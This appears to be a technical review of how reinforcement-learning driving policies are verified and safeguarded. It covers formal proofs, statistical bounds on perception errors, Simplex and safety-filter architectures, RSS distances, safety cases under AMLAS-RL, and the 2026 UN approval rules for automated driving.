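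Proofs also get harder when a controller makes decisions more often. Most tools failed on a benchmark that involves balancing a pole on a cart, with 500 control steps in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after every starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. For the spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA kept growing.

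Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although one tool became much faster. No network in the comparison has more than a thousand neurons or twelve inputs, whereas the Ford van's policy receives more than 500,000 map values. Much of the difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between network and vehicle, since tools can analyse some larger networks on their own.

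Small modelling choices can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a network controlling a pendulum meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and in that model the network violates the specification.

### A proof without a time limit

The proofs in the comparison cover only a fixed length of time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) avoids this limit for driving on a one-lane highway by using an *invariant*. This is a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves, so it always stays true.

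For a car behind another car, the main condition is

x₁ + v₁²/2b + L < x₂ + v₂²/2B

Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the car ahead can never brake harder than B. The condition means that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap between them must exceed 18.75 metres.

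Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a controller never hits the car ahead, however long the trip, if it follows certain rules. The controller must make a decision at least every T seconds. It may accelerate only if its car could still brake in time T seconds later, and otherwise it has to brake. The proof holds even if the car ahead changes its acceleration at any time within its limits.

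To check a neural network, software then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network chooses a forbidden action. The search examines only one decision at a time, so errors don't build up over many steps as they do in reachability analysis. If no such state exists, the network is safe for a trip of any length.

The group tested two networks trained by reinforcement learning in a highway simulator. The checks took 3.6 and 1.9 hours and found both networks unsafe. The group counted 538 crashes for the first network in the simulator's default environment, including one that braking could have prevented, and 4,852 for the second, an improved version. These counts are not crash rates, because the search covers unsafe states however rarely they occur in traffic.

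The group also found a mismatch between the written specification and the simulator. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore speed up to 15 m/s when the network selected "brake". The proof did not apply to networks trained that way, so the group trained new ones with direct braking. The same formulas can also be used to check a network's actions during driving.

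### Assumptions about cameras, drivers and roads

All of these proofs assume that the network receives exact positions and speeds. For a network that uses a camera, a proof would need a formula for every image the camera could record in every situation. Simple physical models of sensors miss effects such as reflected laser beams, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. A learned image generator could imitate these effects, but it is hard to verify at the level of pixels and may not match the real world.

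The usual approach is to give the policy a few numbers from separate perception software and prove that the policy is safe as long as these numbers are accurate to within a fixed margin. The proof covers small position errors, such as a car that appears half a metre too close. It doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the software fails to detect, because no reasonable margin is wide enough to include that error.

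On a road with several lanes, a proof has to assume some restraint from other drivers, and the guarantee ends when a driver breaks that assumption. A car two metres to the side that swerved at 3 m/s² would make contact in about 1.2 seconds. If the proof allowed every driver to do this at any time, no controller could be proved safe. Prebet and colleagues could allow almost any behaviour from other drivers because their cars stay in one lane, never reverse and obey a speed limit.

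Errors in the car model can be handled in a similar way. Engineers add an unknown disturbance of limited size to the model and prove safety for every disturbance within the limit. The car-like benchmark in the 2026 comparison includes such a disturbance, but it changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001 m/s², while a 1% road slope changes it by almost a thousand times as much. A realistic limit would widen the reachable set at every step, so a tool that barely succeeds on the current benchmark might then fail. The highway proof has a comparable weakness because it assumes that the car can always achieve a braking deceleration of at least b, which may not be possible on ice.

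*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) also restricts the network, assuming that it has no memory and that small changes in its input cause limited changes in its output. One of the Volkswagen models with randomised physics had a memory, so a proof about it would have to include the memory's contents in the state.

### Learned certificates of stability

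A *Lyapunov function* is another way to remove the time limit. It assigns every state a number W that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else and smaller after each step. The system then behaves like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl. If it starts below a certain height, it can never climb above that height.

The toy controller has such a function. Its steady state is a speed of 3.5 m/s and a gap of 8.75 metres. With p = v − 3.5 and q = g − 8.75,

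W = p² − 0.5pq + 0.2q²

shrinks by exactly 30% every second, as long as both neurons are active. They are active in every state with W ≤ 0.75, so a car in this region never leaves it, and its gap always stays above 6.4 metres. All the starting states in the earlier example enter the region within four seconds. Together with the true ranges for those four seconds, this proves that the car never hits the one ahead, as long as that car holds its speed.

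For larger networks, nobody can find W by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Several methods train the policy and this certificate together, adding each counterexample they find to the training data. The result is a proof only after software has checked that W decreases at every state in the region, because a certificate that holds at a million sampled states can still fail between them. The check uses the same car model as the other proofs, so a wrong tyre model can invalidate it too.

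### Statistical bounds on perception errors

If nobody can bound the perception error with certainty, it may be enough to bound it with high probability. *Conformal prediction* does this with recorded runs. Engineers measure the largest perception error in each of N runs, sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In a new run, the largest error will stay below this value with probability at least 1 − α. For 99 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

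The method assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new run could equally well have been any of the recorded ones. It needs no assumption about the perception network or the shape of the error distribution.

Geng and colleagues combined such bounds with reachability analysis. Their main example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to build momentum to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a blurred 400 by 600 pixel image, and a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons sets the thrust. The reachability analysis treats the estimated position as the true position plus an error within the conformal bound, instead of analysing the image network.

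Calculating a separate bound for each of the 90 time steps would require at least 1,799 recorded runs and produce very wide bounds, because 95% confidence over the whole run would allow each step to fail only 0.056% of the time. The group noticed that the error depends more on the car's position than on time, so it divided the positions into up to seven regions, each with its own bound. The best region-based version made the reachable sets 21% smaller than the best time-based method did, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. The region-based versions took 96 to 283 hours, for a car with only two state variables. The group also applied the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar and a conventional PID controller.

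A 95% guarantee is also weak for a road vehicle, because it allows up to one run in 20 to leave the calculated set. A run that leaves the set may not end in a crash, but the proof no longer applies to it. N recorded runs can support a confidence of at most N/(N + 1), so a guarantee that fails in no more than one run in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded runs. Calibration therefore faces the same shortage of evidence as fleet tests.

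Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet on a road. In Mountain Car, the group recorded its calibration runs with the same blur as its test runs, so the bounds remained valid even though the image network had been trained on sharp images. Calibration runs from a dry summer do not represent driving on a snowy evening. A software update can also break the condition, because a policy that drives differently receives different images. The engineers then have to record new runs.

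## Safeguards that act while the car is driving

Nobody can yet prove that a large driving policy is safe, but it may be enough to prove that a much simpler component can stop it in time. This component checks each action the policy chooses and can overrule it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to verify the controller. This works only if the simpler component has correct information, acts early enough and cannot be overruled.

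### A backup controller and a switch

The best-known arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a capable but unverified controller (here the policy), a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between the two controllers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it to safely test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

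The switching rule is the difficult part. The backup does most of the driving if the monitor switches too early, and cannot prevent a crash if the monitor switches too late. The offline proofs described earlier can identify the states from which the backup can still keep the car safe, and the monitor has to switch before the car leaves them.

In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. That would be impractical for a car that has braked for a cyclist who has since ridden away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the learned controller take over again when it is safe to do so, and retrains that controller after it has chosen a potentially unsafe action.

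The backup normally needs a safety proof too, which rules out many capable controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation. Before each action, software calculates the whole manoeuvre that the backup would perform from the state the action would lead to. If the manoeuvre is safe, the system performs the action and stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre stored at the previous step. The backup can therefore be a neural network that sometimes gives unsafe commands.

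### One filter step in numbers

A *shield* or *safety filter* checks actions one at a time instead of handing over control for a longer period. When a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, the shield can remove the dangerous ones, as the action masks did in the parking trials. When steering or acceleration is continuous, a filter usually looks for the smallest change that makes the action safe.

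Suppose a car drives at 4 m/s towards a standing obstacle 5 metres away. It can brake at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the filter requires a margin of 0.5 metres. The policy asks to accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The filter calculates the speed v and the gap after that step, then uses the stopping-distance formula to check whether

gap ≥ 0.3v + v²/6 + 0.5

| | First request | Second request |
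|---|---|---|
| Speed after the step | 4.1 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| Gap after the step | 4.60 m | 4.18 m |
| Gap required, with margin | 4.53 m | 4.70 m |
| Decision | Accelerate | Brake instead |

The first request passes with 6 centimetres to spare. The second would leave the car 52 centimetres short of the required distance, so the filter brakes. The car can still stop in time because the filter approved the first request only after checking that the car could stop afterwards. The car covers 1.23 metres during the delay and 2.80 metres while braking, and stops 56 centimetres from the obstacle.

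If the sensors report 5 metres when the true gap is 4.5 metres, the filter makes the same two decisions and the car stops 6 centimetres from the obstacle. An error of 60 centimetres would cause a collision.

The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If it keeps accelerating at 1 m/s² because the previous command is still taking effect, it stops 9 centimetres away, even with perfect sensors. A larger margin would cover both errors, but the car would have to brake earlier every time.

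### A safe distance to a moving car

Keeping a safe distance from a moving car requires assumptions about its driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly" as formulas. The formulas are meant to keep the car from ever causing a crash, although another driver may still hit it.

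For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. As in the highway proof, b is the rear car's minimum braking rate and B the front car's maximum. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped.

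For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. With no limit assumed on the front car's braking, the rear car has to allow for an instant stop, and the distance rises to 47 metres. For cars 5 metres long, the longer distance would cut the capacity of a lane from about 2,700 to 1,400 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values because they determine how cautious every car has to be.

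RSS can also serve as the switching rule in a Simplex system, as *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains. The backup controller brakes when the distance becomes unsafe, and the policy regains control only once the distance exceeds the safe minimum by some margin. Without this margin, the car could alternate rapidly between accelerating and braking.

The formula depends on accurate inputs. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the braking ability of the vehicle ahead is not known exactly, and neither is that of the car itself. Heat, worn tyres, bends and slopes all affect braking. On a surface as slippery as the one in the emergency-swerving test, a 10% downhill slope would reduce the maximum deceleration from 2.9 to 2.0 m/s².

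Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision on the way there. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 9 m/s² might be behind a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 3 m/s². With no response time, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres before the speeds match, so the rear car hits the front car if it starts any closer than that. The researchers add a condition for such cases.

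Dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, each with its own limits, avoids applying the distances needed on icy hills to dry, flat roads. The proof then holds only if the car correctly identifies which conditions it is in.

### A filter that failed on a real truck

A *control barrier function* limits how quickly the car may use up its safety distance. Let h be the actual gap minus the required gap. The filter permits only accelerations for which

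dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.1 per second, the reserve h may shrink at no more than 1 m/s when it is 10 metres and 0.1 m/s when it is 1 metre. At zero it must not shrink, so in theory the gap never falls below the requirement. In car-following, the filter applies the lower of two accelerations: the one requested by the driving controller and the highest one that meets the condition.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a test of this filter on a full-size truck. The truck followed a vehicle at 16 m/s (58 km/h) until that vehicle braked hard to a stop. To keep the runs consistent, the researchers fed the truck a recording of the other vehicle's motion each time. The filter kept the required distance in simulation but repeatedly failed to on the real truck, because the truck responded late to its commands. The actual acceleration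 differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s².

The filter therefore had its own dynamics gap. The researchers reproduced the failure in simulation once they added the measured error to their model. They then made the filter more cautious and tried nine settings, with three runs each. Five settings kept the required distance throughout. One of these lengthened the normal following distance from 25 to about 30 metres, and the most cautious doubled it to about 50 metres.

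The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these runs suggest. For the 30-metre setting, it ensures only that the gap will not fall more than 4.4 metres below the required gap. The required gap at standstill is 2 metres, so the guarantee does not rule out a collision.

Alan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, measured how much a filter reduces performance. Their main controller saved energy by adapting the truck's speed to hills, but it ignored traffic. The filter switched to the acceleration chosen by a separate car-following controller whenever that was lower. They repeated each test 8 to 10 times on a 3-kilometre track, and the gap to the recorded vehicle ahead never reached zero. The energy-saving controller used 23% less energy than the car-following controller alone when the track was empty, and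 18% less with traffic and the filter.

The group also drove the truck on Interstate 75 for just under ten minutes. The filter switched to car-following three times, and the truck used 4.3% less energy than with the car-following controllers alone, based on one run of each kind. Neither truck study used a learned driving controller, so these tests show how the filters work with real brakes but not how often a learned policy would need them.

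### Safeguards around learned policies on real cars

The Ford van did have a learned policy. Besides the speed and lane limits already described, Huang and colleagues programmed the van to brake if the policy produced invalid numbers, the camera or data connection failed, the van left a permitted area, or someone pressed the emergency button. Turning the steering wheel firmly also made the van brake and returned control to the safety driver.

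None of these triggers involves an obstacle in the van's path, so avoiding the parked vehicle depended on the policy and the safety driver. The factory cruise control in the Nashville cars was a more useful safeguard against bad decisions by the policy because it tracked the car ahead.

*Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reverses the usual roles by making a conventional, rule-based driving program the default. The learned policy intervenes only when that program seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the policy is high.

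Establishing such confidence takes many attempts. If the default program handles a situation 80% of the time, 9 successes in 10 attempts are too few to show that a learned policy is better, because the 95% confidence interval for the policy's success rate starts at 56%. After 90 successes in 100 attempts, the interval starts at 82%, and there is a good case for letting the policy act. This much evidence accumulates slowly in rare situations, so the policy may stay inactive in the situations where the default program most needs improvement.

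Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, tested a later version on an experimental vehicle, including at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They report that the system matched or outperformed the default program at every stage of learning. The abstract gives no collision or override counts, so it is weak evidence about reliability. The guarantee is also only that the system will perform no worse than the default program, so the system can still be unsafe if that program is.

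### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A policy trained on dry city streets may behave unpredictably in snow or around animals. To detect such situations, developers can compare the sensor data with the training data, or train several networks on the same task and check whether they agree. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

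Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use several networks that predict what will happen next. Their warning signal is

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the networks' uncertainty and β sets the weight of each. If F exceeds a threshold, a human or a backup controller takes over. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been wrong, which makes the monitor more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings. The group reports fewer safety violations, but only in simulation and with a small robot.

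In this formula, σ is the average of the uncertainties that the individual networks output, and it does not measure how much their predictions differ. If one network predicts a gap of 3 metres and another predicts 9 metres, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres, σ is only 0.2 metres. A monitor should also measure the spread of the predictions, which is large here. This does not help when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same incomplete data. It also does not help when a situation is familiar but dangerous, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road.

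The evidence on how monitors fail in traffic comes from simulation. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes two encounters in which an uncertainty monitor did not prevent a collision. When animals crossed the road, the monitor gave no warning. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, it gave a warning, but not for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger an intervention. The paper uses these examples to promote a different safeguard, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

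Requiring several warnings in a row before intervening reduces false alarms but can delay the response to a real danger. If a monitor runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm in 1% of updates, acting on every alarm would interrupt the drive every ten seconds on average. Requiring three in a row reduces this to about once in 28 hours, assuming errors are independent between updates. Under the same assumption, a monitor that detects a real danger in 70% of updates has only a 34% chance of reacting by the third update.

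In the encounter with the animals, an RSS check requested braking, but it offered little protection because the software could override it. The software also scored the policy's plan and chose that instead.

Counting how often a safeguard intervenes is also important. In the simulated tests in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the conditions for switching to the backup controller never occurred. The supervisor affected the car only through its permanent limits on steering and throttle, so the tests provided no evidence about the switch.

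### Shared errors, excessive caution and late switching

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that the filter often relies on the same perception software as the policy. If the software misses a pedestrian, the policy keeps driving and the filter doesn't intervene. Suppose a policy makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 kilometres and the filter misses 1% of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once every 100,000 kilometres. But if a fifth of the policy's mistakes happen because the shared perception software missed something, the filter misses all of those, and a dangerous action gets through about every 4,800 kilometres.

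The natural remedy is to give the filter its own sensors or a different detection method. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception for this reason. The truck on Interstate 75 measured the gap to a research vehicle by both radar and radio, and the two readings differed by up to 3.5 metres, seven times the margin in the worked example. The filter acted on whichever reading led to the lower acceleration. This protects the truck if one reading overstates the gap, but not if both do. The radio worked only with the specially equipped research vehicle, so the truck relied on radar for all other traffic.

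Filters can also be too cautious. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the required braking can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into a 22-metre gap, and the car then has to brake to restore it. Frequent hard braking also creates a risk for the cars behind. Better knowledge of the road and the car's brakes allows shorter following distances, but drivers who cut in will still sometimes force a choice between safety and progress.

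Safeguards can also act too late. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, argue that many filters check for immediate danger but not whether the policy could handle the situation that follows. Their method identifies the states from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely. As soon as the car leaves these states, a second network corrects the policy's actions to steer the car back, if recovery is still possible.

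In simulations of 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48%. About half remained, although in theory the method guarantees safety whenever recovery is possible. The guarantee requires a predictable environment and exact knowledge of the safe states, but the actual system estimates those states with neural networks. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also uses a learned filter and states that the filter lacks formal guarantees. A learned filter can reduce accidents, but it needs to be verified, much like the policy.

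*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that a safety filter changes how a controller interacts with its surroundings. A policy trained without the filter may keep commanding acceleration after every correction, because its commands were never overridden before. Training with the filter avoids this mismatch and can prevent crashes during training.

If a safety filter prevents every crash during training, the policy may not learn to keep its distance and may come to depend on the filter. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also warns that the policy can become too conservative, because it never experiences some states. The survey suggests relaxing the filter gradually as the policy becomes safer. Developers can also subtract reward for every correction the filter makes, and test the finished policy in simulation with the filter switched off. If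 the crash rate rises sharply, the policy has been relying on the filter.

### Safety drivers and remote staff

A person was the last safeguard in nearly all the road trials. When Li and colleagues trained their policy on an unmanned ground vehicle, people often took over during the first 10,000 steps because the policy's behaviour was still highly random. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its route without help.

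A safety driver has knowledge that a filter lacks and does not depend on the car's cameras, but reacts more slowly. An attentive driver needs roughly a second to brake for an unexpected hazard, and one who has stopped watching the road may need several. In the worked example, the filter starts braking 4.6 metres from the obstacle. If a safety driver decided to brake at that point but took a second to do so, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres for every second of delay.

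Safety drivers therefore have to intervene early, and developers who treat every intervention as a policy error may train the policy to be too cautious. *DRARL* (2025) tries to identify unnecessary interventions by checking whether other road users behaved unexpectedly around the time of the intervention. If they did not, it classifies the intervention as casual rather than as a reason to change the policy.

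Supervision becomes harder as the policy improves. A safety driver who intervenes once a month, rather than every few hundred metres, will find it difficult to stay alert and watch the road constantly. A good record with safety drivers therefore does not guarantee that the same drivers would catch a very rare failure.

Remote staff face an additional delay while the video reaches them and their command returns to the car. If this takes 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4 metres. A lost connection removes the safeguard completely. Remote staff are better suited to helping a car that has already stopped, for example by choosing a way around a blocked lane, so the car must be able to stop without them.

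## Safety standards, safety cases and approval rules

Filters, backup controllers and safety drivers lower the risk, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to sell the car. Manufacturers increasingly support that decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industry standards describe what a safety case should cover, and new approval rules require one. Much of this framework is based on the assumption that people write the software's rules, so parts of it are hard to apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

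### What the standards ask

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily a driver could prevent that harm. Hazards with worse ratings require stricter development rules. Engineers also trace every safety requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to the test that checks it.

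A neural network breaks this chain, because nobody can point to the weights that make a car give way to a pedestrian. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, is a standard measure of thoroughness, but it becomes useless here because a single camera image runs practically every line of a simple network. A policy can also fail when nothing has malfunctioned. When Osiński and colleagues' Volkswagen cut a bend, its sensors and steering worked, and the network did what training had rewarded.

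ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in a system without faults, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, sort situations into safe and hazardous, known and unknown, and try to shrink the hazardous groups. This suits a learned policy much better than fault analysis does, but training can create triggers that no engineer would think of. In simulation, one policy in Tartu ran red lights by driving around the line that represented them. Retraining can also make a known safe situation hazardous, so engineers have to repeat old tests.

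ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, much of it about collecting and checking data sets. Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to check, because the policy's actions determine which situations it encounters in training.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so the developer has to justify one. If a developer trained and tested a policy in the same simulator and reported that it avoided 99.9% of simulated pedestrians, they would also need evidence from outside the simulator that real pedestrians behave similarly.

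### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-known method for building such an argument around a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. Each stage produces one part of the safety argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a test fails. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence.

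AMLAS was made for networks that learn from a fixed set of examples, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL:

| Stage | What AMLAS asks for | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's task, its surroundings and its safety requirements | None |
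| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the network, such as a limit on missed pedestrians | Targets apply to whole sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the vehicle |
| 3. Data | Relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data sets | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification replace the data sets |
| 4. Learning | A log of design choices, and internal test results | The log includes the reward function and any separate cost for violations |
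| 5. Verification | Independent tests and, where possible, proofs | Tests target dangerous situations and use measures other than the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of errors | The log records sequences of states |

In the third stage, which changes most, the simulator has to meet the criteria that AMLAS applies to data. It must reproduce the vehicle's real motion (accuracy), cover the whole operating area (completeness) and supply the inputs that the real sensors would (relevance). The training plan must expose the policy to important situations often enough (balance). The developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

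Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth stages overlap. Developers design the reward in the fourth stage, but the reward affects which situations the policy explores and therefore whether its experience is balanced and complete.

### A worked example and its weak points

The same study demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle should spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo, and it may hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

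| Requirement | 1,000 internal tests | 500 verification tests | 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The tests near the obstacle exposed a weakness that random tests had missed, so the team would have to return to the third stage. This is good evidence for separate, targeted verification. The passing results are less convincing because the 60.2% result from 1,000 tests has a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%, so the policy may well fall short of the first requirement. An average of 15.9 steps also doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20.

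The example also shows why a reward function cannot serve as a requirement specification, since gains in reward can offset the penalty for breaking a limit. The reward grows with progress towards the goal and falls by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. A route with 25 steps in unsafe zones breaks the 20-step limit but loses only 2.5 points, so the policy will take it if the expected gain elsewhere is larger.

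The paper's formulas contain two errors. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward collisions. Two formulas for the software that checks the requirements also swap reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. These are presumably misprints, because the trained vehicle seldom collided, but the same errors in real code could produce a dangerous policy or cause one to be approved. An independent reader can find them quickly by comparing the formulas with the written requirements.

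The vehicle exists only in a simulator, which Imrie and colleagues treat as a perfect copy of its world, so the example doesn't test the transfer to a real vehicle, which is the hardest part of the argument. They plan to use a physical robot next. They also mention a 2024 safety case for a learned controller on the QCar, a small research vehicle, but that work applied only three of the stages, after the controller was finished.

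### A safety case for parking at walking pace

A parking controller is a good example because the car moves slowly and engineers can test it often. Suppose the top claim in its safety case is that the car drives into a person or object no more than once in 10,000 parking attempts. The operational design domain is a set of scanned garages with level, dry floors, normal lighting, marked slots and nobody inside the car. A limiter outside the policy caps the speed at 5 km/h. At that speed, with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², the car stops within 0.74 metres.

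| Sub-claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The car never exceeds 5 km/h | Development of the limiter under ISO 26262, and tests with deliberately induced faults |
| It stops within 0.75 m of a stop command | Brake tests with a full load, worn tyres and dusty floors |
| A monitor detects anything in the area the car's body is about to cross, at least 1 m ahead | Tests with child-sized dummies, dark clothing, glossy pillars and dirty sensors |
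| The policy rarely asks for a dangerous movement | Simulated and real attempts, with every stop by the monitor counted |
| The simulator predicts each type of failure | The same attempts in the simulator and in the garage |
| The car stops when it leaves its operational design domain | Tests with a wet floor, failed lighting and an unknown garage |

The first two claims concern ordinary vehicle engineering and do not depend on the policy. Detection is the weakest part of the argument. In the REAP trials by Li and colleagues, the car collided, or perhaps nearly collided, in 17 of 100 attempts. With a policy of that quality, the monitor could be allowed to miss at most one dangerous movement in 1,700. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 5,100 tests without a miss, and the result holds only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes. The monitor therefore needs sensors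 other than the policy's cameras.

The engineers could also test the top claim directly. This would take about 30,000 attempts without a collision, or 600 hours of driving for one car if attempts averaged 72 seconds, as REAP's did. That is expensive but feasible, unlike driving the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure road deaths. A real safety case would also need a stricter limit for people, because a car can kill a fallen child even at walking pace.

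### When a simulator counts as evidence

Regulators accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, which sells driving simulators, summarises the draft UN rules. Manufacturers must describe each set of simulation tools, including its scope, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also quantify its errors and explain any difference between simulated and real results. The rules do not prescribe how to do this.

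Passing such a check supports only a limited claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about situations the comparison did not cover. They add that this kind of qualification does not establish that perception is robust or that the whole system drives well. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU's version as general and qualitative. It also finds that all five frameworks it compares, including the EU's, assess models one at a time, although a driving simulator combines many.

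That gap in the method could cause a crash in a parking slot with 10 centimetres to spare on each side. If the camera model misplaces a pillar by 6 centimetres and the steering model misplaces the car by 6 centimetres, each error is acceptable by itself, but together they can exceed the margin.

Learned policies make it even harder to compare a simulated car with a real one. Engineers can give both cars the same commands on typical manoeuvres, but a policy may exploit the simulator's errors in less typical ones. The comparison therefore has to cover the situations the finished policy gets into, which can change with each retraining. It also has to look at each type of failure, because in REAP, only the real car crossed the permitted boundary.

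### Approval rules in December 2026

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts afterwards if they are unsafe. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules therefore adopted two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries with type approval and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries with self-certification. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

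UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will be considered adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions that require manufacturers to justify their choice of test scenarios and set targets for how much of the operational design domain the tests cover. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, because one of the provisions it quotes counts real-world tests alongside virtual and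 track tests. Even full coverage wouldn't give a crash rate, since a policy can encounter every type of situation in testing and still fail in one run out of a hundred.

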